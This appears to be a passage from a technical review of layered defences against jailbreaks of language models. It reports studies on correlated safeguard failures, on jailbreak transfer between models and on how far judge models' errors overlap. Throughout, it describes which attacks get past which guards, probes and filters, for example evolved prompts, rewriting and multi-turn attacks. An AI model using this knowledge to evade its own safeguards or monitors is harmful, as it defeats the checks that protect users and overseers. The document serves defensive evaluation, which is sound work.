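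HARC is closest to representation engineering and starts from safety-trained models. On these scores, representation engineering shares two weaknesses with RLHF: early deception and dangerous generalisation. HARC's weakness on code disguise resembles a generalisation failure, because the model doesn't apply what it learned from plain harmful requests to disguised ones. But the table mainly concerns AI systems that become dangerous themselves, and no column covers a user who deliberately suppresses a safety signal. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, although they consider it a promising layer of defence.

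Some of Dung and Mai's scores conflict with the reasons they give for them. Their table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they write that it may be prone to both. Adding those two would give it four failure modes instead of two. That would undermine their claim that it and Scientist AI have the fewest, since representation engineering has only two. They also count capability gains as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text but mark this as unclear in the table. When they compare debate with representation engineering, they treat representation engineering as safe from dangerous generalisation, which contradicts both the table and the reasons they gave earlier.

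A shared failure mode doesn't determine how often two techniques fail together. Dung and Mai mark a technique as vulnerable if a condition gives it a "non-negligible chance" of failing. Suppose the condition holds in 10% of cases and each of two techniques then fails 20% of the time. If their failures are independent within those cases, both fail in 0.4% of all cases. If they always fail together, the figure is 2%. The table would mark both techniques as vulnerable in either case.

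The columns also represent different kinds of problem. A high cost may stop a developer from adopting a technique, but it doesn't make the technique fail in use. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". It is mainly useful for identifying which combinations to test, and it can't provide the probabilities needed to calculate the chance of joint failure.

### Where the comparison with engineering breaks down

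Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because the demands on it are similar from year to year. The probabilities *h*, *r* and *b* are less stable because they depend on the prompts people send. Even without an attacker, the miss rate of the rules in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* was 6.1% on one collection of actions and 52.9% on another. Correlations are also unstable, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that nobody can measure how a safeguard's failures correlate with others' if the available attacks almost never get past it.

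This limits the use of exact figures more than it limits comparisons. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilistic models are most useful for conclusions that hold across a wide range of values, such as which of two designs is more reliable. The ranking of the three designs holds in this way as long as coupling does not change how easily an attack can suppress the signals, but the failure rates of 60%, 30% and 10% depend on the particular values used.

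Unlike a tsunami, an attacker also looks for shared causes of failure. If an attacker sends only prompts that suppress both signals, the harm signal never fails alone, whatever beta factor was estimated from past attacks.

An attacker can choose the most successful attack, so the highest score among the four attacks matters more than the mean. HARC lowered the mean by 79% on each of the two smaller models, but it lowered the highest score by 56% on Llama-3.1-8B and 55% on Qwen-2.5-7B. On Qwen-2.5-72B, the mean fell by 72%, but the highest score fell by only 32%.

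Reactors and language models also respond differently to a lost signal. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when it loses power, whereas a language model answers unless its safety signals are strong enough to trigger a refusal. Coupling the signals doesn't change that default, so a request that activates neither still gets an answer.

To copy the reactor's design, a model would have to refuse every request it did not recognise as harmless. Suppressing the harm signal would then not be enough to jailbreak it, although an attacker could still try to imitate a harmless request. The model would also refuse more harmless requests, because it would turn away those that were unfamiliar.

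## A seven-layer jailbreak defence measured for shared failures

The comparison of coupled and separate designs used invented probabilities. Developers who stack safeguards assume that, in practice, different safeguards seldom miss the same attack. *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on a stack of seven safeguards. The safeguards' failures were strongly correlated, but mainly because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others.

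### Seven safeguards, two models and 100 requests

The stack protected two open 7-billion-parameter models. Vicuna-7B has little safety training, while Llama-2-7b-chat refuses much more readily. The researchers used 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection and 100 matching harmless ones.

Their main attack optimises a fluent prompt for each request against whichever safeguard is in place (the class called "evolved prompts" above). They ran it three times with different random choices, giving 300 attempts per safeguard. For comparison, they also tried adding one fixed adversarial suffix to every request, and sending the requests with no attack. The table gives the results on Vicuna, with attack success rates in the first three numeric columns.

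| Safeguard | What it does | Evolved prompts | Fixed suffix | Plain requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 32% | 7% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 72% | 0% | 7% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with unusual tokens | 74% | 32% | 7% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's activations at layer 8 | 75% | 32% | 3% | 15% |
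| Mid-layer probe | Reads the model's activations at layer 16 | 73% | 29% | 3% | 26% |
| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the answer | 3% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds text that inclines the model to refuse | 75% | 13% | 3% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Has the model answer several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 5% | 3% | 20% |

Only the guard model greatly reduced the success rate of evolved prompts. The aggregator reduced it modestly, and with each of the other five safeguards it stayed within the margin of error for the unprotected model (69% to 79%). The searches against safeguards got more optimisation than the search against the unprotected model, so the two results of 75% don't mean that a safeguard helped the attacker.

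An automated grader classified each answer as harmful or not. Its verdict changed in 4.7% of repeated judgements, so the researchers had it judge every answer five times and used the majority verdict. One researcher also labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. Most were answers for which the grader had given inconsistent verdicts or none. The researcher labelled 494 of the 618 as harmful, compared with 402 by automated grading, so the attack success rates above may be slightly too low.

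### What phi measures

Suppose that two safeguards face the same set of cases, and that the first fails on a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of them and the second on a share *p*<sub>2</sub>. The share on which both fail is

$$
P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}
$$

Here *φ* (phi) is the correlation between the two safeguards' failure records. If it is 0, the rate at which both fail is the product of their separate failure rates. If it is 1, they fail on exactly the same cases.

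For example, if two safeguards each fail on 10% of cases, both fail on 1% of cases when *φ* is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. At 0.5, each safeguard fails on 55% of the cases where the other fails. When both failure rates are small and equal, *φ* is close to the engineers' beta factor.

The formula holds for any two records, so its meaning depends on what counts as a case. Alotaibi and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

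- Do two safeguards fail on the same harmful requests when an attacker optimises against each one separately?
- Do they fail on the same prompts?
- How often does an attack get past the assembled stack?

A developer mainly needs the answer to the question about the assembled stack. The other two measurements are useful only if they help predict that answer.

### Failing on the same requests

The six safeguards other than the guard model form 15 pairs. On Vicuna, *φ* for these pairs ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, which suggests that the safeguards share weaknesses.

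A control experiment undermines that interpretation. The attack is partly random, so two runs don't succeed on exactly the same requests. Alotaibi and colleagues compared three runs against Vicuna with no safeguards. The *φ* between pairs of runs was 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards were above that average, the highest by 0.026. The three control values differ by up to 0.094, so the experiment can't distinguish any pair of safeguards from two runs of the attack on an unprotected model.

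The first version of the study had no such control. It reported values of *φ* between 0.30 and 0.75 and concluded that no pair of safeguards it could measure was independent. Its searches against different safeguards used the same random choices, so the attack could repeat an identical search against two safeguards that didn't interfere with it. The current version gives each search its own random choices.

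Most of the correlation comes from the requests. Some were easy to get answered whichever safeguard was in place, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficult inputs. To estimate the size of this effect, the researchers fitted a model in which the chance of a successful attack depends on the safeguard *d* and the request *i*:

$$
\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{success}_{d,i}) = \alpha_d + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)
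$$

The logit converts a probability into a number without upper or lower limits. *α<sub>d</sub>* represents how easily attacks get past safeguard *d*, and *u<sub>i</sub>* how easy request *i* is to get answered. The estimate of *σ* was 2.73. In this kind of model the remaining chance variation has a variance of π²/3, so the share of the variation that comes from differences between requests is

$$
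\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \pi^2/3} = \frac{2.73^2}{2.73^2 + 3.29} \approx 0.69
$$

The model predicts an average *φ* of 0.487 for the 15 pairs if the difficulty of the requests is all the safeguards have in common. The observed average was 0.585, so difficulty explains about 83% of it. When the researchers instead held constant how often each request had succeeded against the unprotected model, the average fell to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. This more direct method may understate the effect of difficulty, since three runs measure a request's difficulty only roughly. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* had a similar problem, with estimates of how much of its AI judges' agreement came from difficulty ranging from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on how it measured difficulty and defined a miss.

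These results don't show that the safeguards fail independently. If they did, *φ* would be near 0, and the control's *φ* is far above that. Two independent safeguards that each fail on 73% of requests would both fail on 53%. With *φ* at the average of 0.585, they both fail on about 65%. These shared failures reduce the benefit of stacking by the same amount whether they come from the safeguards' design or from the requests they face.

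The control is also easy to match because most of these safeguards barely affected the attack. Testing two safeguards that do nothing is like running the attack twice on an unprotected model, so their *φ* should be close to the control however different their designs are. The result therefore doesn't show whether two effective safeguards would share weaknesses. Only the perturbation aggregator clearly reduced attack success, and its correlations with the other five safeguards were the lowest of any pairs. But its results also varied most from run to run, which lowers its correlation with any other safeguard.

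The guard model's pairs look much more diverse, with *φ* between 0.014 and 0.110. This is largely a matter of arithmetic. If one safeguard fails much less often than the other, their records can't match, and *φ* can't exceed

$$
\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}, \qquad p_1 \le p_2
$$

The guard failed on 3% of attempts and the likelihood filter on 72%, so the correlation between their failures can be at most 0.11. The published values for this pair are at the maximum in all three runs, which means the likelihood filter failed on all nine requests that got past the guard. A correlation as low as 0.11 can look like near-independence even when one safeguard provides no backup for the other.

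### Failing on the same prompts

In a deployed stack, every layer must handle the same prompt, so Alotaibi and colleagues collected the final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against unprotected Vicuna. They then ran all 800 prompts through each safeguard and the unprotected model.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, of 800 | *φ* with the unprotected model | Attack success |
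|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 73.5% |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 0.981 | 72.8% |
| Mid-layer probe | 30 | 0.942 | 71.1% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0.440 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 | 1.4% |

Four of the seven safeguards each let through the model's own answer to at least 770 of the 800 prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked nothing, so *φ* between them was exactly 1. That value reflects only their shared inactivity, and isn't evidence that a filter on text and a probe on activations have identical blind spots. This became clear because the researchers also scored the unprotected model.

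The same explanation covers most of the other pairs. In 18 of the 21 pairs, at most one of the two safeguards changed how the model generated its answer. For those pairs, *φ* was within 0.040 of the smaller of the two safeguards' correlations with the unprotected model, so measuring the two together added almost nothing to measuring each one's effect separately.

This inactivity depends on the thresholds. The researchers tuned the two filters and the two probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions. Stricter thresholds might stop more attacks, but they would also block more harmless requests.

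Prompts optimised against one safeguard also worked against the others. With the guard model excluded, they succeeded 71.7% of the time against their target safeguard and 69.5% of the time against the rest. Most of the safeguards gave the attack nothing to adapt to, so a prompt that worked on the bare model worked nearly everywhere. The high transfer is therefore weaker evidence of a shared weakness than usual. All the figures for shared prompts come from a single run.

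### Attacking the assembled stack

Researchers can predict how a stack of safeguards will perform by testing each one separately and counting the requests on which all of them failed. Alotaibi and colleagues compared this prediction with the results of a direct attack on the assembled stack. The guard model stopped nearly everything, so they repeated the test without it. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards.

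| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Mid-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

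The six-layer stack let through 57.3% of attacks, ten percentage points more than predicted. Multiplying the six safeguards' failure rates, as if they were independent, would have given about 14%. All four pairs also did worse than predicted, and none did better than its stronger safeguard alone. But the six-layer stack beat its strongest safeguard by 7.4 percentage points. With all seven safeguards, too few attacks succeeded to compare the measured rate with the prediction.

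Alotaibi and colleagues attribute these gaps to interactions between the layers, but their own control suggests a simpler explanation for much of the difference. Two separate attacks on unprotected Vicuna each succeed 74% of the time, with a *φ* of 0.620, so by the formula they both succeed on about 67% of requests. If those runs were treated as tests of two safeguards, the predicted success rate against the stack would be 67%, but the actual rate would be 74% because there are no safeguards. That 7-point gap is about the size of the gaps for the four pairs (6.7 to 8.7 points). It arises because a separate search sometimes fails on a request by chance, which lowers the predicted rate as if a safeguard had blocked the attack.

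Whatever the cause, testing the layers separately made the stack look safer than it was. The first version of the study found the opposite. Separate tests of six layers predicted a 19% attack success rate, but a direct attack on all six together found no prompt that worked. The current version sets the thresholds on outside data, which made the token-anomaly filter much more permissive, so the two versions partly tested different stacks. The results also show that failing to find a successful prompt can depend heavily on the search used.

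### Harmless requests that the stack refuses

Any layer in this stack can block an answer, so false refusals accumulate. Alotaibi and colleagues found that at least one safeguard refused 60% of the matched harmless requests when they tested each safeguard separately. The assembled stack refused 83%, compared with the 81% expected if the safeguards had refused independently of one another.

The prediction of 60% is lower than 81% because the safeguards tend to refuse the same harmless requests. This correlation is useful because a second safeguard adds no new false refusals when it refuses the same requests as the first. But the assembled stack refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone, which cancelled the benefit.

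Interaction between layers convincingly explains these extra refusals. The priming prompt and the aggregator both change what the model generates, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The probes also read activations that the other layers have already altered. The runs involved no random search, and all three gave the same result.

The stack refused 99.5% of 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that only sound harmful. The predicted rate was 90%. Both collections are deliberately difficult, so the stack would refuse a smaller share of everyday questions.

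The guard model alone refused 26% of the matched requests and let through 3% of evolved prompts. Adding the six other layers more than tripled those refusals without measurably improving security.

### Why one attack is not enough to rate a safeguard

The guard model's low failure rate depended on the attack. Alotaibi and colleagues repeated the experiment with iterative rewriting, in which another language model revises the prompt. This attack got past the guard 19.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% for evolved prompts, even though it tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request instead of 720. The guard flagged evolved prompts as jailbreak attempts but classified many rewritten requests as harmless.

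The guard cut the success rate of evolved prompts from 74% on unprotected Vicuna to 3%, but it appears to have cut the success rate of rewriting only from 22% to 19%. This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the guard if the search against it was again more heavily optimised. Testing with only evolved prompts would have missed this weakness in the one safeguard that seemed worth keeping.

The likelihood filter is an even more extreme case. It blocked every prompt with the fixed suffix and none of the evolved prompts. A developer who combined its perfect score on suffixes with another safeguard's score on evolved prompts would predict that the stack would block every attack.

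The conclusion about pairs held under the rewriting attack. The control fell to 0.296, and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded it, by 0.030. Holding difficulty constant removed 48% of the average correlation, compared with 71% for evolved prompts.

### How the harm probes performed under attack

The mid-layer probe resembles the harm detectors discussed earlier, and it worked well on plain requests. It ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 93.3% of the time and blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests. But it blocked none of the 300 evolved prompts optimised against it on Vicuna, whose scores averaged 66.4 points lower than those of the plain requests.

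Of the 800 shared prompts, 700 came from searches against other safeguards or the unprotected model, and the probe blocked only 30 of those. This is worse than failing against an attacker who has studied the probe and learned to evade it, because most of the prompts it missed were not designed to evade it.

These results don't show that the model had stopped representing the harm. The probe also distinguished between two collections of harmless text (ranking score 0.792), so it had partly learned to recognise a prompt's source or topic. The early-layer probe was worse, separating the two harmless collections better (0.866) than it separated harmful from harmless requests (0.643). A detector trained on more varied data, or one that reads the answer as well as the prompt, might have held up better.

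The thresholds also did not transfer well to new data. With its threshold set to block 1% of ordinary instructions, the mid-layer probe blocked 26% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, which are much closer in subject to harmful ones.

### What changed on Llama 2

Llama 2 was much harder to attack. Evolved prompts succeeded only 14.7% of the time with no safeguard, and none of 300 attempts got through the full seven-layer stack, which left little to measure. The control values for *φ* were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too scattered for a useful comparison with the pairs. If Alotaibi and colleagues had stopped after two runs, their only control value would have been 0.504. No pair exceeded it, so the Vicuna result would have seemed confirmed.

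Difficulty explained 34% of the average correlation on this model, instead of 71%, so developers can't assume the same share for other stacks. More of the correlation could also come from shared weaknesses in the safeguards' designs, although the data are too noisy to identify any.

The gap between predicted and measured attack success reappeared. Without the guard model, the stack let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3%. The refusal-priming prompt, its strongest layer, let through 5.3% on its own, so the other five layers brought no visible gain.

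Llama 2 also made false refusals impossible to compare. Even without any of the seven safeguards, it refused half of the matched harmless requests, and with all seven it refused every one.

The mid-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, up from 30, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway, so its results still had a *φ* of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. The token-anomaly filter blocked fewer, 295, but its *φ* with the unprotected model fell to 0.520, so it was stopping prompts that would otherwise have worked. A layer can therefore block many prompts while adding very little protection. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreak guardrails on other models in their review, *SoK*, and suggest that a similar overlap explains why the guardrail that detected the most attacks did not produce the lowest attack success rate.

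Comparing attack success rates from separate searches can be misleading. On Llama 2, attacks succeeded 50% of the time against the perturbation aggregator and 14.7% against the unprotected model, because the search against the aggregator found stronger prompts. In one run, the researchers also gave those prompts to the unprotected model, and 42% succeeded, compared with 53% through the aggregator. The remaining difference could be due to chance.

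### How far the results extend

Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. The study also used only one collection of harmful requests and two families of adaptive attack. Its method works best where safeguards fail often, so it is least informative about the strong safeguards that developers most want to combine.

Luo and Han (2026) found in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that layering worked much better. They evaluated 19 attacks and 15 defences, then tested combinations of defences against five representative attacks. On two older models, their three recommended combinations cut attack success by 87% to 97% but lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 8% to 10%. On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the combinations cut attack success by 85% to 100%, but false refusals on XSTest rose from zero to between 1.2% and 8.0%.

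The contrast is partly due to the choice of safeguards. Luo and Han combined mostly classifiers that were effective on their own, whereas six of the seven safeguards in the other stack did little against evolved prompts. Luo and Han also selected attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks that target a specific defence.

The figures for two guard models that checked the answers suggest some overlap in the attacks they missed. The models cut attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% separately and by 83.7% together. If they had failed independently, the shares they let through would have multiplied, giving a cut of 90.4%. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over five attacks, and differences in difficulty between those attacks could produce the same shortfall.

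Both studies cover only single-message attacks. Wang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that unfolds over a conversation. It succeeded 91% of the time against unprotected Llama 3 8B, 64% of the time against one guardrail set-up, and between 85% and 97% of the time against the others they tried. Other researchers have defeated safeguard pipelines stage by stage, a strategy that the attacks on the seven-layer stack did not use.

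## Which differences between safeguards keep their failures apart

Most layers of the seven-layer stack barely affected the attack, so the experiment could not show which kinds of safeguard fail on different cases. A developer who wants a second safeguard can choose another model, a model from another company, or a mechanism that isn't a language model. These choices differ in how much their failures overlap with those of the first safeguard.

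### When a jailbreak works on a second model

If an attack made for one model also works on another, the second model would be a poor backup for the first. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied when this happens in 20 open chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Every model received the same 10,329 adversarial prompts, which apply 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests.

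Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help they gave. An attack's strength is the average of the ten scores, and the attack succeeds if the highest score is at least 0.5. Repeating each prompt mattered because the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged all the way from 0 to 1.

To measure how alike two models are, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless instructions. For each model, they recorded the activations at the last token of every prompt, four-fifths of the way through the layers. They then listed the 100 other prompts whose activations lay closest to it. Each entry in such a list is a link between two prompts. If *G<sub>A</sub>* and *G<sub>B</sub>* are the sets of links in models *A* and *B*, the similarity of the models is

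$$
\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}
$$

Suppose that, for each prompt, the two models' lists of 100 neighbours have 50 in common. The lists then contain 150 different neighbours in total, so the similarity is 50/150, or a third. Since the measure uses only harmless prompts, a developer can calculate it without running any attacks.

The next test measured how well an attack's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). The score is the probability that an attack that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than one that fails, so 0.5 is chance. Across the 380 source-target pairs, highly similar models never had a low score. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the score rose fairly steadily with similarity.

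Some dissimilar models also had high scores, so low similarity does not guarantee that two models will fail on different jailbreaks. A few jailbreak strategies may work on almost any chat model. Similarity is therefore more useful for ruling out a bad backup than for identifying a good one.

### Making two models more alike

The correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes transfer, because similar models may also have had similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly. They used distillation, fine-tuning one model (the student) to imitate another model's answers to harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals so that it kept refusing plainly harmful requests. The training data included none of the other model's answers to harmful requests.

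In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other. Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when a Qwen model learned from a larger Gemma model. The two then shared about 59 neighbours in 100, up from about 44. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. After this training, jailbreaks that were strong against the student worked better against the model it had imitated, whether they came from the fixed collection or were optimised against the student.

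The experiment makes a causal link much more plausible, although fine-tuning changes more than similarity. For example, it may have made the student resist all but the strongest attacks, which tend to work on other models anyway. Training the student on a third model's answers would help to test this. If similarity is the cause, transfer to the original target should then rise less. Angell and colleagues also used only three pairs and trained each once.

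If training on a model's harmless answers is enough to pass on a weakness, developers have reason to avoid building a guard model from the model it protects, or training it on that model's answers. The evidence is indirect, because all 20 models in the study answered requests, whereas a guard classifies text. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers, which developers can inspect and update separately. But many of these classifiers are fine-tuned language models, and running one outside the protected model doesn't make it process text differently from that model.

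Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found much less transfer in an earlier study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They attacked more than 40 open models that accept images as well as text. Their optimised images always defeated the models they were made for but almost never worked on others, even those that shared a vision component or a language model with the original target. An image that defeated eight models at once still failed on models outside the group.

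The exceptions were nearly identical models. When two models started from the same weights and one had some additional training data, an image made for the first raised the second's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training of the same model gradually removed the weakness. Images optimised against eight models closely related to a target worked almost as well on the target, except when it had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

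The two studies may disagree because they tested different types of attack. An optimised image can exploit numerical details of a model that a little more training changes, while many text jailbreaks use strategies, such as roleplay, that any capable model can follow. A second model could therefore be a good backup against optimised images but a poor one against those text jailbreaks.

### Whether another company's model makes different mistakes

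Language models also share mistakes that no attacker has provoked. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

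Coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard but only 2.2 points on the second. Sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6 points on the first. On the second, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Two of the best models from different companies may therefore be less diverse than a developer expects.

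These figures don't apply directly to safeguards. A guard model gives one of two verdicts, so two guards that are both wrong always agree. A developer needs to know how often both are wrong on the same case.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. In its simplest form, their measure is

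$$
\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}
$$

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often two models agree and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. On yes-or-no questions, two models with 90% accuracy would agree 82% of the time by chance, since both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree 91% of the time, *κ* is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each possible answer.

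Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and using a different architecture such as Mamba did not seem enough to avoid it. Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the trend, because two accurate models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. The study used the same leaderboard as the larger of Kim and colleagues' two datasets, so the two studies are not fully separate evidence.

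Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A guard that resembles the protected model might approve answers it should block, although this experiment did not involve harmful content.

The closest comparison with safeguards comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which uses phi to compare the errors of nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 such items, the average phi between two judges was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ̄* the average phi:

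$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2
$$

At this level of correlation, the number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, no matter how many judges join the panel. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Judges from the same model family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families, with an average phi of 0.44 compared with 0.39. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest phi was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.9 votes, fewer than all nine judges were worth together.

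One working safeguard is enough to block a request, but with the same phi, more harmful requests would still get through. If two judges each miss 10% of harmful requests, 4.5% would get past both, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

Difficulty explained less than 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The true share could be larger, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and an item that is easy for people may still be hard for language models. In the seven-layer stack, where the researchers estimated difficulty from the attacks' success, difficulty explained most of the correlation on Vicuna.

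Evidence from code generation supports the same conclusion. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Voting in groups of five raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. Choosing different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

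*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two models gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would be perfectly correlated even though neither had used any information.

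Using a safeguard from a different company may achieve so little because the two systems still have much in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists six things that two AI systems may share: training data, model lineage, training procedure, surrounding tools, method of checking, and the standard they check against. A different company usually brings a different training procedure and sometimes a different lineage, but companies train on much of the same public text. Using a fixed rule or a mathematical proof changes the method of checking.

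### Fixed rules and model judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* also compares changing the model with changing the mechanism. It tests agent safeguards on 1,119 actions, 560 of which the safeguards should block. Three of the four model judges come from Anthropic and one comes from OpenAI.

The measure *n* introduced earlier counts what the paper calls multiplication-equivalent layers, so two independent safeguards are worth 2. For the rules, with 75 misses, and one judge, with 59 misses, of which 7 were shared, it is

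$$
n = \frac{\ln(7/560)}{\ln\!\big(\sqrt{75\times 59}\,/\,560\big)} = \frac{-4.38}{-2.13} \approx 2.06
$$

Two judges that each missed 59 of 560 cases, with 29 misses in common, are equivalent to only ln(29/560)/ln(59/560), or about 1.32, independent judges. The second judge was more accurate than the rules but added much less protection than they did.

If two safeguards have different miss rates, *n* stays above 1 even when every miss by the better one is also a miss by the other. The lowest possible value is

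$$
n_{\min} = \frac{\ln(\min_i p_i)}{\ln g}
$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* are the separate miss rates and *g* is their geometric mean. The table gives this floor next to each result. It counts an action sent to a human reviewer as missed, because the safeguard did not stop it.

| Combination | Harmful actions missed by every member, of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges from one company | 35 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.32 | 1.05 to 1.15 |
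| Two judges from different companies | 27 to 32 | 1.34 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Four judges together were worth fewer layers than the rules combined with any one judge. The small advantage of using judges from two companies may not be real, because the OpenAI judge's verdicts came from an older collection with different batch sizes and no record of the model version. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, had complete records and covered 431 of the harmful actions. Pairing it with each of the other judges gave only 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.83 when it was paired with the rules.

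Adding the rules to three of the judges also caught more than adding the fourth judge did. Summed over the four ways to choose the three, the rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had missed, while the fourth judge caught 22. If actions sent to a human reviewer count as caught, the advantage is smaller, with 31 caught by the rules and 21 by the fourth judge.

Making a safeguard more accurate doesn't necessarily make it a better backup. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Nearly all of the new catches were actions that all four judges already blocked.

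### What the rules leave uncovered

These results do not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. The study found no significant correlation between their failures, but a small sample can miss a real one. It also formally tested whether the odds ratio, which is 1 when failures are independent, lay between 0.5 and 2. No pairing of the rules with a judge passed after correction for multiple tests. For the rules and the OpenAI judge, the plausible range for the odds ratio was 0.31 to 10.

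The result was also weaker on another research team's collection of risky commands, where each safeguard missed most of the commands. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, while two judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules and a judge still overlapped less than two judges did, but the rules had lost about half of their apparent independence. Most of the extra overlap between the rules and the judges came from commands that were hard for all the safeguards.

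The rules' 53% miss rate on one collection, mentioned earlier, comes from areas they were not written to cover, such as cloud identity and network access. Even a fully independent safeguard with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses.

The study did not test an adaptive attacker, who could look for an action that no rule matches and word it to mislead the judge. It also compared only two mechanisms, pattern matching and general-purpose chat models. Fine-tuned guard models and probes lie somewhere between these, and the study doesn't show how much separation they would provide.

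### Choosing a backup for a coupled model

If coupling works as intended, most of the remaining failures come from requests whose harm the model doesn't recognise. A backup therefore has to recognise that harm itself or block the harmful result another way.

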